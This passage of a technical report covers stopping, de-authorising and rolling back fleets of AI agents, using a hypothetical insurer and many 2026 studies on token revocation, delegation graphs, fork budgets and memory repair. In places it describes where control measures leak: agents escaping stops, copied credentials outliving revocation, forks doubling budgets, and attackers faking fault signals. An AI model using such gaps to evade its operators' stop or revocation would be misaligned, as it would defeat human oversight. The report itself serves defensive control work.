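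Operators should keep a stop channel despite these risks, but it should only be able to pause agents, not change their software or give them new instructions. Someone who stole access to it could then interrupt the service but not take control of it. Agents should have no access to the channel. An operator could also split the fleet into groups and let each responder stop only some of the groups.

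Requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide stop makes stolen access less useful but delays the stop. If finding the second person takes five minutes, the fast-spreading fault grows by 41% during that time. A reasonable compromise is to let one person pause the fleet at once and alert several colleagues, who can review the decision. AWS asks for approval from more than one person to restore a quarantined agent but not to quarantine it, so waiting for approval doesn't give a fault more time to spread.

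Failing closed suits some agents better than others. OpenAI's research can wait while engineers repair a control system, but an agent that monitors hospital patients can't simply stop. Its operator would need a fallback that works without the agent, such as an alarm that calls a nurse.

### What to automate and what to leave to people

People respond slowly, particularly at night, and the fastest faults leave them no time to discuss what to do. But an automatic system acts on the signals its designers chose, and an attacker who knows those signals could trigger stops by making healthy agents look faulty. The system can also fail when needed, as OpenAI's did in September.

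It is probably best to automate stops that are small and easy to undo, and to leave large ones to people. When the insurer's monitor raises an alarm, it could immediately pause the agent and its access to shared memory, then page a responder to decide whether to stop the rest of the fleet. Without that automatic pause, a fault that doubles every ten minutes could grow eightfold in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows for checking an alert.

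A fast-spreading fault may also justify an automatic stop for the whole fleet. The insurer could set one to trigger if, say, 20 agents in different regions show the same serious fault within ten minutes. Staff should also have a manual stop command sent by a separate route, so that one broken component can't disable both the automatic stop and the manual one.

### What a drill should measure

AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, including isolation, evidence capture and fallbacks for dependent workflows. A drill that only checks whether the stop command runs would miss most of the problems OpenAI had in July and September.

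| What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the first sign to the alert, the decision and the last stop | Which stage causes the delay |
| Agents stopped as a share of all those in the registry | Instances that the command doesn't reach |
| Model requests, messages and payments after the stop | Scripts, queues and sub-agents that are still active |
| Evidence that investigators can read afterwards | Snapshots that are incomplete or unusable |
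| Work that staff and fallback systems can handle | How long the business can afford a stop |

The time until the last agent stops is more informative than the average stopping time. Suppose 990 agents each take a minute to stop and the other ten each take an hour. The average is about 1.6 minutes, which hides the ten agents that responders most need to find. Similarly, OpenAI found the last checkpoint in July, six days after staff had reported a complete shutdown.

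A drill should include a few harmless test agents that a stop could easily miss, such as one on a second model provider, one started by a timer and one that a programmer launched outside the usual software. Responders shouldn't know where the test agents are. If the stop misses one, it would probably miss a real agent in the same place.

The insurer should test its suppliers too, by calling the model provider's emergency contact at night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act. It should also switch off the control system in a test environment to see whether the agents stop and whether staff can still use the manual command.

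Testing on the live fleet can cause the disruption it is meant to prevent, so the insurer could start with one region at a quiet hour. The backlog will probably limit how long a test can last. The fleet handles about 1,670 claims an hour, so if staff can process 2,000 a day by hand, a one-hour stop would leave them with most of a day's work.

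## How is permission withdrawn from an agent's descendants?

Stopping an agent doesn't withdraw its authority. The agent may have passed some of that authority to sub-agents, which can pass it on again, perhaps to agents that another company runs. Responders therefore have to withdraw authority from both the agent and its descendants.

### Why cancelling one credential leaves others alive

Agents often prove their authority with an access token, a signed file that states what the holder may do and until when. In Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, a service that receives a token checks the signature and expiry date itself and usually doesn't contact Entra ID again (ERNW, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). So when an administrator disables an agent's account, a token issued earlier, and any copy of it, can keep working until it expires.

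In some systems, an agent can use its own token to make a narrower one without contacting the issuer. For example, one of the hypothetical insurer's claims agents with access to every policy might give a sub-agent a token for just one. This is quick, but the issuer may not know that the new token exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that revocation is extremely hard, or even impossible, if services check tokens entirely offline. One of its remedies is for the service to check every token in the chain, back to the original grant. Revoking any token then disables everything below it, but each request takes longer as the chain grows.

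Some work can continue after a credential is revoked because it no longer needs one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the agent's process has ended. Before that, the agent had put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Another worker can read the message and complete the reservation, so the action still takes place.

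In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, a scheduled action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only cut off the authority at its source. The action failed in the two runs that also installed a block at the system carrying it out. So the insurer still has to hold its payment queue after revoking an agent's token.

### How long each method leaves a permission open

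An operator can let credentials expire quickly, send revocation messages to the services that accept them, or make those services check with the issuer. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives formulas for how many unauthorised requests an agent can make in the meantime. If it makes v requests a minute and its token has a lifetime of L minutes, expiry alone allows up to

v × L

requests after the operator withdraws permission. If a revocation message takes d minutes to arrive, the limit is v × d. The table assumes an agent that makes 10 requests a minute.

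| Method | Longest time the permission still works | Requests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no revocation message | 1 hour | 600 |
| Five-minute token, no revocation message | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Revocation message that takes 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 150 |
| 28-hour token whose revocation message never arrives | 28 hours | 16,800 |
| Token that allows 50 requests | Until the agent has used them | 50 |

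These are maximums. If the operator withdraws permission at a random moment, half of the token's lifetime is left on average.

Short token lifetimes work even when nobody knows which copies exist, but they make the fleet depend on the issuer. With five-minute tokens, the insurer's 1,000 agents would renew 288,000 times a day, and an outage at the issuer would stop all of them within five minutes. One-hour tokens would need only 24,000 renewals a day and would let many agents keep working through a short outage.

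Access tokens can have longer lifetimes if services receive a message when permission is revoked. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system in which Entra ID notifies services of events such as a disabled account. Tokens last an hour by default, but up to 28 hours in sessions that use this system. The messages can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, according to a Microsoft estimate in Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The messages shorten the time a token keeps working after permission is withdrawn, but if one is lost, the token works for much longer than an ordinary one would.

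Only some Microsoft 365 services use the system. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft has been extending it to service principals, the accounts that programs use and that agents often run under. An operator would do best to combine revocation messages with fairly short token lifetimes, so that any token the messages miss soon expires.

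Limiting the number of requests protects against fast agents. If a compromised agent sped up to 1,000 requests a minute, a five-minute token would allow 5,000 requests, but a 50-request token would still allow only 50. Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per time step. After revocation, it performed 6,000 more under a 60-step expiry, 2,400 if it checked its permission every 23 steps, 500 if the revocation message took five steps to arrive, and 50 under a limit of 50. These results match the formulas exactly because the agent worked at a constant rate, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how real systems perform.

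The request limit performed less well in another of Parakhin's simulations, which had ten slower agents and three levels of delegation. It allowed 32 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for messages. Expiry did fairly well because the tokens were close to expiring when the revocation came. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so the insurer's 1,000 agents could still make 50,000 requests between them, and an attacker could choose the 50 most harmful requests for each. Lower limits require more frequent renewals, with one operation in ten needing a renewal if the limit is ten.

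A service could ask the issuer before every action, but then it must decide what to do if it gets no answer. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access to infrastructure, refuses high-consequence actions unless it has fresh revocation data. Services may store that data for a limited time. The insurer could likewise require a fresh check for every payment but let agents look up policies using a check made a few minutes earlier.

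Services that can't contact the issuer need another way to detect that an agent has lost its authority. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes making a sub-agent's credential work only with recent proof that its parent is still running. The service checks the proof with a stored key and its own clock. When the operator shuts down the parent, the proofs stop and its descendants' credentials lapse. However, a parent's crash would also disable sub-agents that are working properly.

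### VERA: who should lose authority

Suppose the insurer's claims agent and fraud agent both use a document reader, a third agent that extracts text from scanned forms. If the insurer withdraws the claims agent's permission to use the document reader, should the document reader lose its access to the forms?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a general rule for such cases. Draw a delegation graph G with an arrow from each agent or person that gives authority to each agent that receives it. The arrows start from a root, a source of authority that everyone trusts, such as the insurer's access-control service. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from the root. Let reach(G) be the set of agents with such a path. If the operator withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

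reach(G) minus reach(G without e)

These are the agents for which every path from the root used e. Let A be the claims agent, B the fraud agent, C the document reader and D a sub-agent of the document reader. The first of VERA's two small graphs has these arrows:

root → A, root → B, A → C, B → C, C → D

The insurer withdraws A → C.

reach(G) = {A, B, C, D}

reach(G without A → C) = {A, B, C, D}

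The two sets are the same, so no agent should lose authority. C still has authority from B, and D still has it through C. But many systems treat delegation as a tree and would cut off C and everything below it. This over-revocation would stop two sound agents, and the fraud agent could no longer get its documents read.

In the second graph there is only one path, and D belongs to another organisation, such as a repair company.

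root → A → C → D

The insurer again withdraws A → C.

reach(G) = {A, C, D}

reach(G without A → C) = {A}

C and D should both lose authority. A system that searches only the insurer's own records would revoke C's authority but miss D. This error, called under-revocation, leaves D, the repair company's agent, with access that nobody still authorises.

Keeping C active in the first graph doesn't mean it should finish the jobs A gave it. Zhu and Wang point out that a shared worker could continue A's work under B's authority, so they propose recording which authority each piece of work relies on. After an authority is withdrawn, work that relied on it has to end unless another current authority is sufficient and the system formally switches the work to that one.

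### Why the graph has to include old delegations

An operator can't apply the formula with only a list of each agent's current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the company withdraws authority from the agent's manager. If the agent's authority came only through the manager, the export must not go ahead. If the company had also authorised the agent directly, it may go ahead. The agent has the same permissions in both cases until the withdrawal.

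Choi and colleagues prove that, for one permission and N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different delegation histories can look the same to anyone who knows only which agents can reach which others. Telling them apart requires at least N(N−1)/2 bits of further information. For 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 bits, or about 62 kilobytes. This takes little storage, but an operator that discards a redundant delegation may not be able to recover it during an incident.

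Agents' own summaries are a poor substitute. Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Given a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right in at most two pairs. When a trusted program also supplied its decision, they got both right in 15 or 16. The insurer should use ordinary software, not an agent, to decide who has authority.

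### Why simultaneous withdrawals need one calculation

Suppose the insurer withdraws both A → C and B → C in the first graph. If it uses the original graph to calculate the effect of each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that no agent loses authority, and combining the two results won't change that. But with both arrows gone, no path leads to C or D, so both should lose authority.

For a set R of withdrawn delegations, the operator has to calculate

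reach(G) minus reach(G without R)

It could also process the withdrawals one after another if it updated the graph each time, but two responders or two servers might work from the same outdated copy. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in 200 random graphs. Calculating the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. It missed 0.24 agents per set on average and five at most. Responders often withdraw several delegations at once during an incident, so that is when the error is most likely to occur.

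### How another organisation can check the result

The repair company may want proof that D has lost its authority, but the insurer may not want to reveal its whole delegation graph. With VERA, the insurer can send a signed proof that contains one intact path from the root for every agent that keeps its authority. For every agent that loses it, the proof includes the complete list of delegations the agent had accepted, signed by the organisation that runs the agent. Each delegation on that list must either have been withdrawn or come from another agent that has lost authority.

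The agents that lose authority and those that keep it must together match a signed list of all agents that had authority before the withdrawal. This prevents an issuer from leaving an agent out, or from hiding a valid delegation so that an agent that still has authority appears to have lost it. VERA's checker rejected all 40 forged proofs that hid a valid delegation in this way.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, calculating which agents lose authority takes about two milliseconds, and checking the proof takes just under half a second. A service has to do this only when a revocation arrives, not on every request. The proof doesn't offer much privacy, since it is 69% as large as the full signed graph.

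### What the LangGraph tests found

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces with 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had received authority from more than one parent. In eight, agents shared another agent across organisational boundaries.

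The researchers then withdrew delegations and compared several rules. In 320 cases, the agent that lost a delegation had another parent. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all of these cases, while the tree rule always removed it.

| Rule | Exactly right, out of 1,960 withdrawals | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None in this test |
| Recheck every agent against the complete graph | 100% | None, but the checker needs the whole graph |
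| Cut the agent and everything below it | 35.7% | Cuts shared agents |
| Cut only within one organisation | 49.0% | Misses descendants elsewhere |

VERA's perfect score is partly true by definition, because the researchers used its formula as the correct answer. The comparison is more useful for showing how often the simpler rules differ from VERA's. The 20 repetitions mainly test whether the software is stable, so the evidence about how common shared agents are comes from 25 cases the researchers designed. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and in 31 of those graphs an agent or step had more than one parent. That suggests shared agents are common, although the arrows in these graphs don't always represent a transfer of authority.

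VERA's formula assumes that authority from any one parent is enough to keep an agent active. If the insurer requires both the claims manager and the fraud team to authorise an agent that makes large payments, withdrawing either approval should stop the agent, but VERA would leave it active. Other rules, such as requiring two approvals out of three, would also need a different formula. VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't deliver that decision to the services that must enforce it.

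### Why a compromised agent must lose all its authority

Suppose an attacker has taken control of the document reader in the first graph. The claims team notices and withdraws A → C. VERA correctly finds that C keeps its authority through B, so the attacker can still use that authority.

Responders need to remove C itself. They should withdraw every delegation to C in one calculation, revoke its keys and stop it from receiving new ones. In the first graph, C and D would then both lose authority. Liu and colleagues agree that revoking a whole agent is the appropriate response to a stolen key.

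Even then, revoking authority along the delegation graph may leave a dangerous agent active. If D also had authority directly from B, D would keep that authority after C was removed, even if C had given D false instructions the day before. Responders should therefore also check C's descendants against the affected set, because an agent in that set may need quarantine even if its authority is valid.

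### When a revocation has taken effect

The programs that enforce a revocation are often separate from the one that issues it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up to VERA that shares two of its authors, divides the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement from a receiving server. The server then stores the message, every gateway between the agents and their tools applies the revocation, and finally no forbidden action takes effect.

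The researchers' main experiment used eight gateways, split evenly between two receiving servers. They cut the connection between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the issuer had no sign of a problem. But its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls that agents should no longer have been able to make, and all 112 created real files or database records. The result was the same in all 60 trials. The rate of about 50% reflects how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, not how often such failures happen.

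They also gave an agent running GPT-4.1 mini ten tasks and revoked its authority partway through. In 20 runs where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 calls afterward, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where the revocation didn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 calls afterward and changed files or databases 145 times.

An operator should get confirmation from every gateway before treating a revocation as complete. The insurer should also check the bank's records for later payments, because a gateway could confirm the revocation and still let a payment through. Liu and colleagues compared ways to verify a revocation on eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that relied on the server's storage wrongly accepted the other seven, and one that relied on the gateways' confirmations wrongly accepted five. Also checking for later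 actions gave the right answer in all eight, although the researchers had designed both the cases and the check.

### How a fork can double a budget

Authority can also multiply when agents change or copy themselves. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and creates two forks. If each fork receives the same limit as its parent, both pass a check that their limit is no higher than the parent's, but together they can spend 200 units.

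Permissions can combine in a similar way. One fork might keep access to customers' medical records while the other keeps the ability to email outsiders. Together they could send out the records, which nobody had authorised any agent to do. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore requires a single agent's grant to cover the whole action, including where the data comes from and where it goes.

The protocol also makes forks divide the parent's authority instead of copying it. If the parent had a budget of b and has spent s, the budgets of its two forks must satisfy

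b₁ + b₂ ≤ b − s

A parent that has used 25 of its 100 units can pass at most 75 to its forks, for example 50 to one and 25 to the other. If the first fork then divides again before using any, its own forks share 50. The parent loses its authority in the same step that activates the forks, so all three can never use units at the same time. A crash during that step leaves either the parent or the forks active, never both.

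When the insurer made its fraud agent in March, the claims agent carried on. Under the protocol, the old claims agent would instead end, and the fraud agent and a new version of the claims agent would replace it. The prototype is stricter because only one fork can inherit each type of action. The insurer couldn't use it to turn one payment agent into two, although the theory behind it allows permissions with a limited number of holders.

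### Cutting off an ancestor

In Zhu and Wang's design, every version of an agent has a record containing its own mark and the marks of all its ancestors. To cut off a version and all its descendants, the operator adds that version's mark to a permanent list. Before every protected action, such as a payment, a checkpoint outside the agents' control compares the agent's record with the list and refuses the action if they have any mark in common.

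Suppose version 5 of the claims agent developed a fault in February. In March the insurer replaced it with claims version 6 and fraud version 1. In April claims version 7 replaced version 6 and introduced a second fault.

| Agent | Marks in its record | If the insurer cuts version 7 | If the insurer cuts version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims version 7 | Claims 5, 6 and 7 | Loses authority | Loses authority |
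| Fraud version 1 | Claims 5, fraud 1 | Keeps authority | Loses authority |

Responders can withdraw permission without first finding every descendant. A fraud agent that has been offline for a month, or a fork that somebody starts next week, will have the cut mark in its record when it next tries to make a payment. Zhu and Wang prove that this works at any depth, provided the records of descent are complete. Withdrawing permission doesn't undo payments that the checkpoint has already accepted.

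Withdrawing an ancestor's permission can also disable sound agents, as it would the fraud agent if programmers had already removed February's fault from it. The operator can reauthorise such an agent, but deleting the old marks from its record isn't enough. Someone outside the control of the agent's developer must issue a new grant based on a new review. The agent then gets a new identity with no parent, and its authority comes only from the new grant, though it may still use the old code.

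Reauthorising agents can interrupt a business's work. Zhu and Wang group agents into populations with a shared limit on their authority, and the operator can restart a population under a new grant only when every agent in it is inactive. If the insurer had put its claims and fraud agents in one population, it would have to stop both to reauthorise either. Smaller populations would avoid this, but the insurer would then need another way to limit their total spending.

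### Why a restored version gets a new identity

When an agent is restored to an earlier version, Zhu and Wang's registry gives that version a new number so that revoked permissions don't come back with it. The new number also prevents an agent from spending its budget, returning to an earlier version and spending the budget again. The protocol treats the restored version as a successor of the current agent, so it needs a new approval and can receive only what is left of the budget. In one of their tests, an agent had spent 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

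If the insurer cuts version 5 and then tries to restore version 4 as the successor of version 7, the restored agent will inherit version 5's mark and the checkpoint will refuse its payments. The insurer would then have to reauthorise the agent under a new grant. Responders should know who can issue that grant before they make the cut, or they may lack the authority to run the restored agent even though its software is sound.

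### What the tests of the protocol covered

Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. The cases included harmless code changes, attempts to gain more authority, copied budgets and restored versions. The prototype got all 32 right, whether it received commands directly or as messages. The researchers also tried four simpler rules.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
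|---|---|
| Keep authority as long as the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose software has changed | 18 |
| Withdraw authority along delegation links | 23 |
| Compare each successor separately with its parent's limits | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 |

The first rule allowed everything and the second refused everything, so neither is much use to an operator that updates its agents. The fourth rule did well, but one of its three errors involved the copied budget. The scores don't measure how often each rule would fail in practice, because the researchers chose the cases and based the simpler rules on their own reduced versions of other approaches.

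The researchers also stopped the prototype at 16 points while it was replacing one agent with another, and each time it recovered with exactly one of the two active. In another test, the prototype replaced agents based on two public projects, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent that modifies its own code), and then refused actions by the old versions. Each replacement was a single change prepared in advance. Nobody has yet tested the protocol on a large population of agents that keep changing on their own.

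The prototype also doesn't verify who is sending a command, which a real operator would need. Its single-parent records can't represent a document reader that has authority from both the claims agent and the fraud agent. An operator with shared agents would need both a record of each agent's versions and something like VERA to handle delegation between agents.

The most demanding assumption is that every protected action passes through the trusted checkpoint. The insurer could come close to this for payments by keeping the bank's credentials only in the checkpoint. Email is harder. If a claims agent has copied a mailbox password, its descendants can log in directly, and cutting off their ancestor has no effect until somebody changes the password.

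## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

Withdrawing an agent's permissions prevents further harm, but it doesn't repair what the agent has already changed. The operator still has to return each affected layer to a sound state. The table lists the layers from easiest to hardest to restore.

| Layer | Method | What the operator needs beforehand | What can still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
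| Model version and prompt | Switch back to the earlier version | The earlier version, and a record of what it ran with | Work done in the meantime |
| Code and tools | Reinstall a fixed release and restore saved files | Stored releases, and copies of files from before each change | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Memory and search indexes | Remove what came from the fault and rebuild it from sound sources | The origin of every note | Unrecorded copies, lost good notes |
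| Fine-tuned weights | Return to earlier weights or retrain | Old checkpoints and lists of training data | Influence that unlearning leaves behind |
| Business data | Reverse the faulty entries | The author, time and old value of each change | Decisions based on the wrong entries |
| Actions in the outside world | Offset them with another action | A matching action for each tool | Whatever nobody can take back |

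### Models, prompts and code

The hypothetical insurer can return all 1,000 claims agents to last week's model by changing one setting, provided its supplier still offers that model. It should return to a combination of model and prompt it has tested, because a prompt written for the new model may not suit the old one. The manifests show which parts ran together. The agents also need to restart their current tasks, since their context windows still contain text from the faulty version. Even this simplest kind of rollback took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o.

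Code is nearly as easy to replace if the operator has kept earlier releases and their fingerprints. But reinstalling it doesn't restore files the agents have edited. L3M, Amazon's research software for running agents, uses a journal to handle those files.

1. Before an agent changes a file, the surrounding software saves the old contents in Git.
2. At the end of each turn, it groups the saved copies into one journal entry and notes the state of the agent's code branches.
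3. To rewind to an earlier turn, it restores every file changed since then and resets the branches.
4. It adds a marker to the agent's log. The model no longer sees the later turns, but investigators still can.

Suppose agent 417 changes a letter template in turn 12 and emails a letter based on it to a policyholder in turn 14. Rewinding to turn 11 restores the template, but the policyholder still has the letter. Rewinding also removes the record of the email from the model's context, so the agent might send another letter unless someone tells it about the first.

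Eisenach and colleagues prove that a restored file matches the original, assuming that Git returns exactly what it stored. Git keeps the stored copies only until it clears out old data. A rewind can't undo a command that has already run or recall anything that has left the machine, such as a web request or code pushed to another server. By default, L3M requires a review before any irreversible action that has no preset limit on its reach. Sending data only to an approved server counts as such a limit, so the upload goes ahead without review even though nobody can undo it.

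### Why memory needs rebuilding

Responders can repair a shared memory by restoring a copy of the whole database from before the fault. If a false note entered the insurer's database ten days ago, this would discard what the agents have since learned from about 400,000 claims. If responders dated the fault too late, the restored copy would still contain the note. Removing only the false note and everything derived from it keeps more of what the agents learned, but responders need to know where each note came from.

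*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory store containing 30 false entries. Each way received the score

2EU / (E + U) × R

where E measures how much false material was removed, U how much useful memory was kept, and R how well the store resisted the false material's return. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A method that removed every false entry, lost half the useful ones and let nothing return would score 0.67. The best method scored 0.64 by deleting every entry from an untrusted source. Software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false entries read like ordinary facts.

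Responders also have to decide the order of repair. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every item derived from the bad source before repairing any. It then rebuilds items from the sources that are still valid, tests them, and returns an item to use only if everything it depends on has also been repaired. Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of affected items available to agents after a source changed. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design if the records of each item's origin are complete.

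Much of the withdrawn memory was never restored. After a source was corrected, MemoRepair rebuilt 45% of the candidates for repair in one benchmark and 33% in another. After a source was deleted, it rebuilt 22% and 5%, often because the lost items couldn't be recreated without that source. Trying to repair everything did only slightly better. An operator should therefore keep original documents and conversations, not just the agents' summaries.

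Some derived notes don't need rebuilding. Suppose an agent noted that a claim needs a second check because the garage is new and the amount is high, either of which would be enough. If the garage turns out not to be new, the claim still needs a second check because the amount is high.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested which conclusions need repair after a fact is corrected, using a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. A language model recorded just the facts supporting each conclusion. Its records captured about half the full lineage in the longest chains of reasoning, but they led to 95–100% of the outdated conclusions, compared with about two-thirds for random records with the same number of links. When every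 step in a chain is essential, few links can be left out of the record.

When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they removed the conclusion too. In an incident, the insurer could first hold back every note derived from the false one, then quickly release those that still have enough support.

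Agents that keep working during the repair can undo it. An agent that read the false note may save a summary of it after responders have removed the original. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects a write if a newer value has replaced the one the agent started from. When a belief proves false, MemTX also cancels the beliefs derived from it, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and lists the resulting actions as either needing compensation or irreversible. But it can't repair a note whose origin nobody recorded.

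Agents do not reliably clean up after themselves when asked. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When malicious content had entered memory, the agents removed it and kept all the required good memories in only 56% of cases.

Correcting an agent's memory doesn't repair plans the agent made while the memory was wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes tracing the error through the agent's claims, plans and tool calls, and repeating only the steps that no longer have independent support.

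### How far descendant repair has got

The October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* draws on 683 papers and finds little evidence on repairing descendants, or on what happens once repaired agents start learning again. Most of the research covers screening new memories, controlling their use and blocking harmful actions. For example, SafeEvolve, a system described in the survey, retires risky skills. In tests, agents didn't retrieve the retired skills again, but the tests didn't check whether material derived from those skills was still in use.

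The survey recommends that a recovery report state which descendants responders repaired and tested, which they couldn't inspect, and what uncertainty remains. It also recommends letting users and auditors challenge the result and reopen the repair. For example, the insurer might report that it had repaired 1,180 of 1,200 known derived notes and couldn't inspect the other 20, which were in a garage's system. This would be more useful than reporting that the false note is gone.

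### Weights trained on tainted data

If the insurer fine-tuned a model on claims records that include a faulty agent's work, correcting the records won't change the model. The easiest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before that training. If the fine-tuning produced a separate adapter, the insurer can remove the adapter instead. Either way, the insurer loses whatever the model learned from the good examples.

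Retraining recovers that learning. The insurer repeats the fine-tuning on the clean base model without the bad examples. This is a modest job for an adapter trained on 100,000 claims, but retraining a large base model can take months and be very expensive. The operator also has to identify the bad examples. If it can't, it may have to leave out everything from the affected period.

Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. It takes fairly little compute, but as of 2026 nobody can generally guarantee that the data's influence is gone, and the information may only be harder to reach. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that one well-known method had suppressed. Researchers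 are still working on this weakness, as in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that the operator wants to keep, and its success is hard to measure. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on recovering "erased" knowledge through step-by-step reasoning, on auditing collateral damage, and on why benchmarks are "weak measures of progress". A faulty claims agent may also have passed on a slight tendency to overpay, which is harder to specify for removal than a fact or a book.

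Unlearning is therefore better for reducing harm while a clean model is being trained than for closing an incident. Operators that frequently fine-tune models should keep the base weights, regular checkpoints and a list of the data used to train each one. They also need to find every model merged with or trained from the tainted one, because removing the first adapter won't repair the others.

### Business data

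Databases usually have backups and a log of changes, so an operator can restore one to almost any earlier moment. But people and working agents have usually been using the same database. If 200 of the insurer's 1,000 agents were faulty for a day, they handled about 8,000 claims. Restoring the whole claims database to that morning would also erase the other 800 agents' work on about 32,000 claims.

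The insurer could instead reverse only the changes that the 200 agents made. That requires a record of which agent made each change, when it did so and what the old value was, so the agents can't share one database account. Responders can add a correcting entry and leave the wrong one visible, as accountants usually do, so that investigators can still see what happened.

Some records will have changed again since the agent edited them. If an agent set a repair cost too high and an employee then approved the claim, restoring the old cost would leave an approval based on a figure that is no longer in the record. Someone has to review those claims individually.

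### Actions in the outside world

An operator can't roll back a payment that has reached someone's account, but can ask for the money back. A step that offsets an earlier one is called a compensating transaction. Database designers developed the idea for long jobs that cross several systems. They split each job into a series of smaller steps, called a saga, and gave each step an action that offsets it.

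*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. The software logs every tool call and pairs tools with others that undo them, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, RAC first retries and looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the bookings in reverse order, using the confirmation numbers in the log. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and model use than methods that leave recovery to a language model.

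If RAC can't find an opposite for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default, which Perera and colleagues describe as a simplification, is dangerous. The insurer should assume that such a tool does have side effects and send any action that uses it to a person.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. For the insurer, an unsent payment is compensable, but a payment already made is only partially compensable because the recipient may have spent it. A medical report sent to the wrong person is non-compensable. When agents work at the same time, offsetting one agent's action may disrupt work another agent has built on it.

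It is easier to delay an action than to compensate for it afterwards. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outgoing messages and requests in an outbox until software has checked the whole task. If the check fails, Cordon discards them and restores the local files. In 45 test workflows that would otherwise have broken a policy, Cordon caught every violation before release, compared with 14 for existing kinds of defence. The researchers chose the workflows, and a fault that the check doesn't recognise would still get through. Once a message leaves the outbox, the operator can only record it and try to compensate for its effects.

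Outside services could make recovery easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that they accept an identifier for each task, pass it on to other services and reverse everything linked to it on request. Most services weren't built for this, and how long they should keep actions reversible is an open question. Few agent systems are built for rollback either. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

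### AIR: can an agent repair its own incidents?

*AIR* tested automated detection, repair and prevention together. Developers write rules in plain language, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. For example, after an agent runs code, a rule may require a check for copies of a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. If the agent finds one, it deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain and ends its task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

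The researchers tested AIR on coding agents, agents acting in a simulated home and web-browsing agents, all running GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged the results by hand. The table totals the results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Prevention rule worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 judged repairable | 535 |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
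| Web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 7 of its 25 incident categories. The researchers classed the other 18, which include deleting files and posting them online, as irreversible. About 78% of the code agent's incidents could not be repaired, and AIR could only try to prevent them from recurring.

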